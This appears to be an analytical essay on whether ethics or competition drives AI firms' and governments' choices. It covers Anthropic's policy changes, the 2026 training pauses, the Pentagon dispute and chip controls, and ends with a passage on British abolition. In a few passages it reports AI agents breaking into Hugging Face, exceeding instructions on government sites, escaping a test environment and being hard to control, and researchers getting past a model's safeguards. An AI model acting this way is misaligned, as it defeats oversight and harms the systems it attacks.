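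*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows that the promise always allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the dangerous levels without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

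A promise that a company can drop in this way is a poor commitment device. Unlike the users of moral AI in Ao and Wu's model, Anthropic could stop keeping its promise as soon as a less careful rival caught up, which is when others would most want to rely on it. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

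Anthropic (2026) described earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a partial success when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It said those versions had pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had used since May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

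The next levels were harder. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft by hostile states as "currently not possible".

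Anthropic's main justification was that if it stopped to build safeguards and its competitors did not, less responsible companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument that careful people must build dangerous AI before careless people do. Its other justification was that the old policy encouraged self-deception. Staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had could force the company to pause.

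Version 3.0 lists safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. The first list includes the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards, and accept any delay they require, only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to report publicly on risk at regular intervals, publish nonbinding safety goals, and make a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards work better at a similar cost.

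Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They also criticize Anthropic for omissions that competition does not excuse. It could have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as requiring its board to approve the release of highly capable models or setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. If only collective action could solve the problem, it should also have campaigned harder for regulation.

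The February decision is close to what a selection account would predict, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already paid for and gave up those that threatened its competitive position. It is weaker evidence that the promise was only for show, because a company that cared only about appearances could have kept the popular wording and used the exit when it needed to.

### From a prize nobody can restrain to a call for restraint

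A month before the change, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI is so powerful and so great a prize that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize describe similar incentives but mostly welcome the result, whereas Amodei presented the difficulty of restraint as one of the dangers.

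Support for restraint grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It acknowledged that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course* later reported more than 1,200 signatures.

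Signing the petition took little sacrifice, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed it. It was more awkward at Meta. Huxiu's Chinese report *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected on the same day, calling predictions of doom and centralised regulation the greater danger. Zuckerberg's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition. Nobody would have predicted this from his employer's interests, so it is a small piece of evidence against the strong rationalisation thesis.

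In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face intrusion showed how badly a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and speed limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

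In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research on strong models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to change his mind, but Anthropic's interests had changed too. In 2023 it was behind OpenAI, and a pause could have kept it there. By September 2026, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

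Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the essay. Their approval shows little about what they would give up, because Amodei said that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. What a company does before its rivals agree to slow down is therefore much better evidence of what it would give up.

### Two companies slow down

OpenAI acted first, after failures of its own. It had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In late September it stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). *OpenAI pauses training a second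 time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent had also escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite the improvements OpenAI had made since the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might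 slow down or hold models back.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this and other measures as first steps towards rules he wanted Congress to impose on everyone. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Anthropic would begin with 14 days.

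Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

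In February, Anthropic had said it would accept stronger safeguards than its rivals only if it had a clear lead. By November, many people thought it was ahead, and OpenAI had already lost time to its own pauses, so the delay was less of a reversal than it looks. Anthropic seems to have become more careful when doing so put it at less of a disadvantage. However, Amodei describes a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which does not suggest a clear lead.

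### Four explanations

People explain this slowdown in at least four ways. The companies' leaders may believe that going faster would be wrong. They may fear an accident and the lawsuits that would follow. They may want regulations that keep competitors out. Or, in Anthropic's case, the company may have wanted to look responsible before listing its shares. These motives can operate together, but each would lead us to expect somewhat different conduct:

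| Explanation | Cost | Duration | Rivals | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | The company accepts real losses, even if it gets no credit. | It waits until the safety work is done. | It slows down even if rivals gain from this. | It accepts checks that may embarrass it. |
| **Fear of accidents and liability** | It spends up to the damages it hopes to avoid. | It waits until it has fixed a known fault. | It reacts to its own failures and to similar ones elsewhere. | It wants faults found, but not evidence for lawsuits. |
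| **Regulation that shuts out competitors** | It spends little except on lobbying. | It waits until a law passes. | Leading companies agree, and those behind them object. | It wants compulsory checks that smaller companies cannot afford. |
| **Preparation for a stock listing** | It spends only what reassures investors. | It waits until it has sold the shares. | Companies with no listing ahead do not follow. | It prefers its own statements to independent findings. |

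### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would have given up almost half its lead. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved staff into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

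Anthropic probably gave up less than a six-week pause implies, because a company with valuable models benefits from better security anyway and can do other useful work while it waits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would now spend the time on their later training, as it might have done without the pause. Answering that would require details of how Anthropic used its computers before and after the announcement.

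Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, to $98.85, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. One day's price is weak evidence, though, since other news may have moved it.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. If he is right, Anthropic's record is evidence that moral views sometimes affect its conduct, but we can't use it to predict when they will.

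### Is a short delay a sign of weak conviction?

The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei recommended for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

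Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day offer is absurdly small. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After the offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the slower speed from 50 to 85, though he thinks the driver should stop.

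Amodei disagrees that stopping is the right response. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Nobody outside the company can enforce that promise, because it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

A sincere person who shares his view might well choose a short delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, gave illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds the decisive AI system and 60 per cent if anyone else does, and that Anthropic has an even chance of building it first. The overall chance is then 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if Anthropic drops out.

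Suppose a short delay would lower Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 50 to 45 per cent. The delay is worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's own system more likely to turn out well by more than about 2 percentage points. If a longer delay would lower the chance of finishing first to 30 per cent, the improvement would have to be more than 13 points. Someone who accepts these numbers could choose the short delay on purely moral grounds, so choosing a short delay does not by itself show that the conviction is weak.

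The numbers are based on two assumptions that favour Anthropic: that it is more careful than its rivals, and that its participation does not make the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz disputes the second, arguing that a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race. If Anthropic's presence reduced everyone's chances by more than 10 percentage points, Anthropic would do better to leave the race.

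We will learn more from what Anthropic does in January than we did from what it did in November. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Extending it while a rival was training a stronger model would be expensive and hard to explain as an attempt to please investors. We would learn much less if Anthropic resumed on schedule, because it might just have finished the work.

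### Fear of accidents

OpenAI acted much as a company afraid of accidents would. Both its pauses followed failures of its own agents, and it tied the September pause to new safeguards. Moral concern could have led to the same decision, but OpenAI had enough practical reasons to pause without it.

Anthropic is a harder case because Amodei says that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, caused the November delay. The company may still have acted out of fear, since companies can learn from each other's accidents. Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. He expected that a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company that caused this could face ruin, so it would have reason to take more care out of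 both self-interest and concern for the victims.

The essay's proposals on liability help separate the two a little. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that complying with those laws should not protect a company from being sued. A company motivated mainly by fear of lawsuits would be more likely to ask for protection in return for accepting regulation.

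### A bid to shut out competitors?

Huxiu reports that some critics saw the July petition as an attempt to change the rules by leading companies that were losing ground. Meta's objection is what we would expect if the leaders wanted regulation that would hurt the companies behind them. Amodei's November proposals would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, which a large company can usually afford more easily than a small one. He also supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest foreign competitors. He has a separate reason to support them, since he believes it would be dangerous for authoritarian states to lead in AI.

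Other parts of Amodei's proposals fit this explanation less well. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted to use regulation as a barrier to competitors would have reason to prefer a single national law it had helped write, since stricter state laws could bind it too. A speed limit would also restrict the leading companies most directly and might let others catch up.

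Even if Amodei means every word, Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, or that the head of the leading company should have so much say over the pace. Someone can be honest about the danger and still rationalise about who should be in charge.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The September essay therefore came while the company was preparing to sell shares. Talk of responsibility may have appealed to some investors, but warning that its product could take over the internet seems a risky way to attract them.

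Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing. If it had expected the delay to increase demand for its shares, it would have had good reason to announce it earlier, so the timing counts against the idea that the delay was an advertisement for the sale. But the company may have preferred to announce a potentially unpopular decision once the sale was over. It also still needed to please investors after 19 November. The share price had fallen below the initial $83 in the week before the announcement, and The Straits Times cites investor pressure as one reason the 14 days fell so far short of Amodei's own recommendation.

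### Who can check

Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny than it would need just to keep up appearances. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. METR then published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which was unwelcome news for anyone hoping for slower progress. This arrangement is more consistent with moral conviction than with ethics washing, because false claims are riskier when an evaluator can publish bad news.

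But Anthropic still controls part of what the public can see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it would justify secrecy on safety grounds, but a company protecting its trade secrets could conveniently give the same reason. Outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration mattered more.

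The same difficulty applies to the delay. METR's staff could in principle check whether Anthropic was pre-training a new model, but they would find it harder to judge what the company would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected an employee to expose Anthropic if the delay was a cover for racing ahead. This is plausible if the company lied outright, since many people would have to keep quiet, but less so if the pause merely coincided with a gap in the training schedule.

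### Employees' morals as a company's incentives

The moral views of a company's employees are among the incentives its managers face, but all four explanations treat the company as a single decision-maker. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible.

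If he is right, a manager with no moral views might adopt a safety measure to hire engineers who do have moral views. The measure would follow from the company's incentives, as the rationalisation thesis predicts, but those incentives would exist only because many engineers sincerely cared about safety. The strong form of the thesis would then be wrong about the engineers, even if it were right about the manager. These incentives should weaken as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

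The evidence for this mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz finds it believable but says that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice just to fit in, which could give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

It also works only for practices that candidates can see. Someone choosing between job offers can easily compare the companies' published safety policies, but will find it much harder to learn how each company uses its unreleased models. Employees told Axios that these were the models they were most worried about.

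## What governments select for

A government can demand to see a company's unreleased models, which job applicants cannot inspect, and can block their release. Governments also have more ordinary ways to affect which AI systems spread. An army that buys a model gives its developer money and makes the model look safer to other customers. A ban takes a product off the market, and a licensing requirement allows only systems that pass a test. A subsidy, such as the roughly $39 billion for chip factories in the US CHIPS Act of 2022, helps its recipients grow faster than their rivals. A control on chip exports slows every developer who can no longer get the chips.

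Governments could use these powers to favour careful AI, obedient AI or simply powerful AI. One school of thought in international relations holds that rivalry leaves them little choice.

### Why states copy what makes their rivals strong

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave this claim its classic form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself. States that do this badly suffer, and the rest copy whatever made their rivals strong, especially weapons. Competing states therefore become more alike. Like Alchian, Waltz did not need to assume that anyone was rational, because states that fail to copy success fall behind regardless of what their leaders think. Dafoe's theory applies similar reasoning to whole societies over centuries.

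If Waltz is right and AI agents give one great power a large military advantage, the others will adopt them even if their citizens are horrified by machines that choose whom to kill. But Waltz did not think rivalry determined every decision. States cease to exist much less often than firms do, so a large state can ignore competitive pressure for years.

States may also arm when none of them wants to attack. In 1950 John Herz called this the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to defend itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Suppose two states each get 4 if neither builds a certain military AI system and 2 if both do. A state that builds alone gets 3, and one that abstains alone gets 0. Both do best if neither builds. But a state that thinks its rival will abstain with probability p expects 4p from abstaining and 3p + 2(1 − p) from building, so it should abstain only if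 p is above two thirds. A programme that one side regards as purely defensive can easily push the other side's estimate below that.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as either, since a hospital can use it to repair its computers and an intelligence agency can use it to break into them.

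### What Anthropic refused

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is close to what Waltz would predict. The Department of War (2026) issued it in January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Hegseth wanted the newest frontier models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Defense One (2026) explained that under these terms AI would have to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

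Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. The company allowed nearly every military use but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exclusions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

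The Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act. Amodei said the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential, and he still refused to remove the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon applied the label, which Amodei said it had never before used on an American company.

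Anyone who had told Anthropic that another company would supply the Pentagon if it didn't would have been right. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement, and Google was close to one, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams. OpenAI reached its own deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

But the terms were still open to argument. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" but lists red lines that include both of Anthropic's. The contract rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so this limit depends heavily on that law and policy. For further protection, OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud, keeps its filters in place, and involves its own staff. It also told the government that Anthropic should not get the label.

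Many users objected to the deal, and The Decoder reports that they pushed Claude above ChatGPT to first place in the App Store. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Four days earlier, Amodei had described the use of such data as a gap in the law. The protest may not have caused the change, since OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clear and the Pentagon said it had never planned such surveillance. Still, Anthropic lost the customer, and OpenAI's contract now stated one of Anthropic's two conditions more explicitly than before.

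### How the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation in March. In August she ruled that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties" on the company for criticizing the government's views (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

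On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform authorised tasks. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. Some contractors may go further than the ruling requires, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

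The Pentagon objected to a developer's power to refuse, not to Claude's abilities. Waltz's theory explains this only in part. Rivalry gives an army a reason to avoid depending on a company that might say no, but also a reason to keep a model it already uses for intelligence and planning. Because other frontier models were available, giving up Claude was an acceptable loss for the Pentagon. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the same rivalry might have led the Pentagon to accept its conditions.

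Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and the $200 million contract was about 0.02 per cent of that. But the label could have driven away other customers and done much more damage than losing the contract, and Anthropic knew about that threat when it refused. This is fairly good evidence that its moral views affected its conduct, even though the refusal later proved popular. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

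### A pledge that Google dropped

Google's experience is closer to what a determinist would expect. In 2018, about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the programme, so the protest changed what Google built but didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the technology.

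Google removed the pledge in February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They may have sincerely changed their minds, but any company in a democracy could use the same argument to justify any weapon. Some of Google's staff still supported limits on military use. In February 2026, more than 100 of them asked for limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). They were asking managers to restore by choice something the company had once promised publicly, which suggests that a voluntary pledge gives little protection once a company's leaders want to compete for military work.

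### Two models disappear for 19 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the limit at 90 days, and Mondaq describes the reduction as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

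On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight completed it. If so, the ban kept very little from foreign attackers. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but others can easily repeat the test.

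The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The government had in effect imposed a safety tax, although it is doubtful how much this improved safety. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had other reasons to settle the dispute, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would not like the government being able to switch off its products at any time.

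Other developers learned from this without being punished themselves. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this bad news, and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is much friendlier to the technology industry, but it also describes the result as involuntary licensing. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He is more worried that a president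 could use the same power to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

The June episode is hard to reconcile with the view that states always choose power. The United States took its strongest public models away from its own businesses during a race with China. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A realist can answer that the government was keeping a weapon from its enemies. But if rivalry can justify both releasing a model quickly and withholding it, we can't use rivalry to predict which a government will do. The episode also doesn't show that a government could hold back a valuable model for long, since the United States relented in less than three weeks.

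### Controlling the chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could get around this by renting chips in data centres outside China. From 19 November 2026, a new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

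The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. At one major release a year, Moonshot would produce three in three years, while a rival releasing one every six months would produce six. Moonshot would not necessarily progress at half the speed, because it might make each release a bigger improvement.

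The chip controls apply to Moonshot because it is Chinese, regardless of how it behaves. It had just removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, but doing so gets it no more chips. Such controls may weaken a rival state, but they give its developers no reason to be careful. A company short of chips may be more tempted to save on testing.

Export controls on chips can also worsen the security dilemma. American officials can describe the controls as a defence against Chinese military AI, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China weak, and they give China a strong reason to build its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose one of its few means of slowing Chinese AI.

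Rivalry with China has not consistently determined American chip policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again that summer, and in December said it would permit sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. These changes in policy did not follow changes in China's military strength. They show that a government has considerable discretion even during an arms race, although the arguments for selling were mostly about money and market share.

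### Three political systems and one technology

Three proposals before the US Congress would go much further than the June order. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them on 4 December in "The strongest AI bills yet". Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

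A state that cared only about outrunning its rivals would hardly consider that last power. But none of the proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. If Congress passes a strong version while China is close behind, that will be substantial evidence against the determinist reading. The determinist prediction will be correct if Congress removes everything that might slow American companies.

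In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But such surveys don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue, and politicians can ignore a popular view that few voters act on.

Differences between countries are better evidence of choice, because laws show what governments were willing to impose. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Since 2023, China has required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment first. The United States has no comparable general law, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes its approach as intervening case by case without clear rules. A chatbot that criticises the ruling party can therefore succeed in one market and be illegal in another.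 All three powers want to lead in AI, so the competition between them cannot explain these differences.

Governments' rules are most alike for military AI, where rivalry is most direct. The European law exempts military and national security uses, the Chinese measures cover only services offered to the public, and the Pentagon wants to be able to use AI for any lawful purpose. Europe also felt economic pressure, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The determinist view that competition decides what gets built therefore seems about right for weapons and much too strong for the AI that most people use, though the two are hard to separate when one model can serve both purposes. Even for weapons, states have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves, and whether moral argument had much to do with it has to be judged from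 the historical record.

### Whose preferences a government enforces

A law changes which AI systems prosper whatever the motives behind it, so politics is a selection pressure. It can also be how people's moral views affect which systems spread. In the worked example of the inspector and the fine, the rule reversed the result without changing any developer's values. But somebody had to want the rule, and voters who object to mass surveillance might want such a rule for purely moral reasons. It would let them influence companies whose products they never buy.

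Officials can use the same powers for other purposes. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it. If companies conclude that criticising the government is dangerous, those that survive will tend to be deferential as well as competitive, and their products may become deferential too. The AI systems that spread would then reflect what officials want, which may not be what voters think is right.

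Voters select politicians, and companies try to influence the choice. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Both sides evidently expect elections to affect the rules. They would have little reason to spend this money if rivalry with China had already determined what the rules would be.

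Voters can push for a different rule only if they know the current one. The administration reportedly finalised its framework for new models in August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

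## When moral argument has prevailed over interest: the historical record

In 1807 Britain's Parliament banned the country's slave trade. Most British adults could not vote, and British ships had been carrying about half of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave traders. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to moral conviction and how much to self-interest, a dispute that closely resembles the one about AI.

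### Was the slave trade already failing?

Older British historians credited abolition to "saints" such as the politician William Wilberforce. Eric Williams, who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, rejected that account in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). As Petley (2012) explains in *Rethinking the fall of the planter class*, Williams thought American independence had begun an "uninterrupted decline" of Britain's sugar islands. In his account, the planters depended on a monopoly while industrialists who wanted free trade were gaining power. British capitalists had supported slavery when they needed the West Indies, and turned against it when the monopoly got in their way. If Williams was right, the moral argument succeeded only because its opponents were already losing power.

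Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, checked the supposed decline of British slavery against trade figures and found that the slave trade was thriving. He concluded that public pressure had made Britain destroy it at the expense of its own economy. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, reports that ships carried an average of 80,000 enslaved Africans across the Atlantic each year between 1780 and 1810, when the trade was at its height. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, the British Caribbean produced about 60 per cent of the world's sugar and half its coffee. British slavery declined only after abolition.

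Even so, some people could have gained from ending a profitable trade. Morgan points out that planters on the older islands needed fewer new captives and would benefit if newer colonies such as Demerara could not expand. In *Geopolitics and institutional change*, Leon-Ablan (2026) argues that Britain's wartime conquest of colonies with vast areas of undeveloped sugar land was central to winning Parliament's support. David Beck Ryden emphasises a glut of sugar. According to a review in sehepunkte of his *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition, 1783-1807* (2009), prices collapsed in 1806 and the planters asked for subsidies, which made it easier to argue that they were already buying too many slaves. The reviewer finds this plausible but notes that the economic case played little part in the Commons debates.

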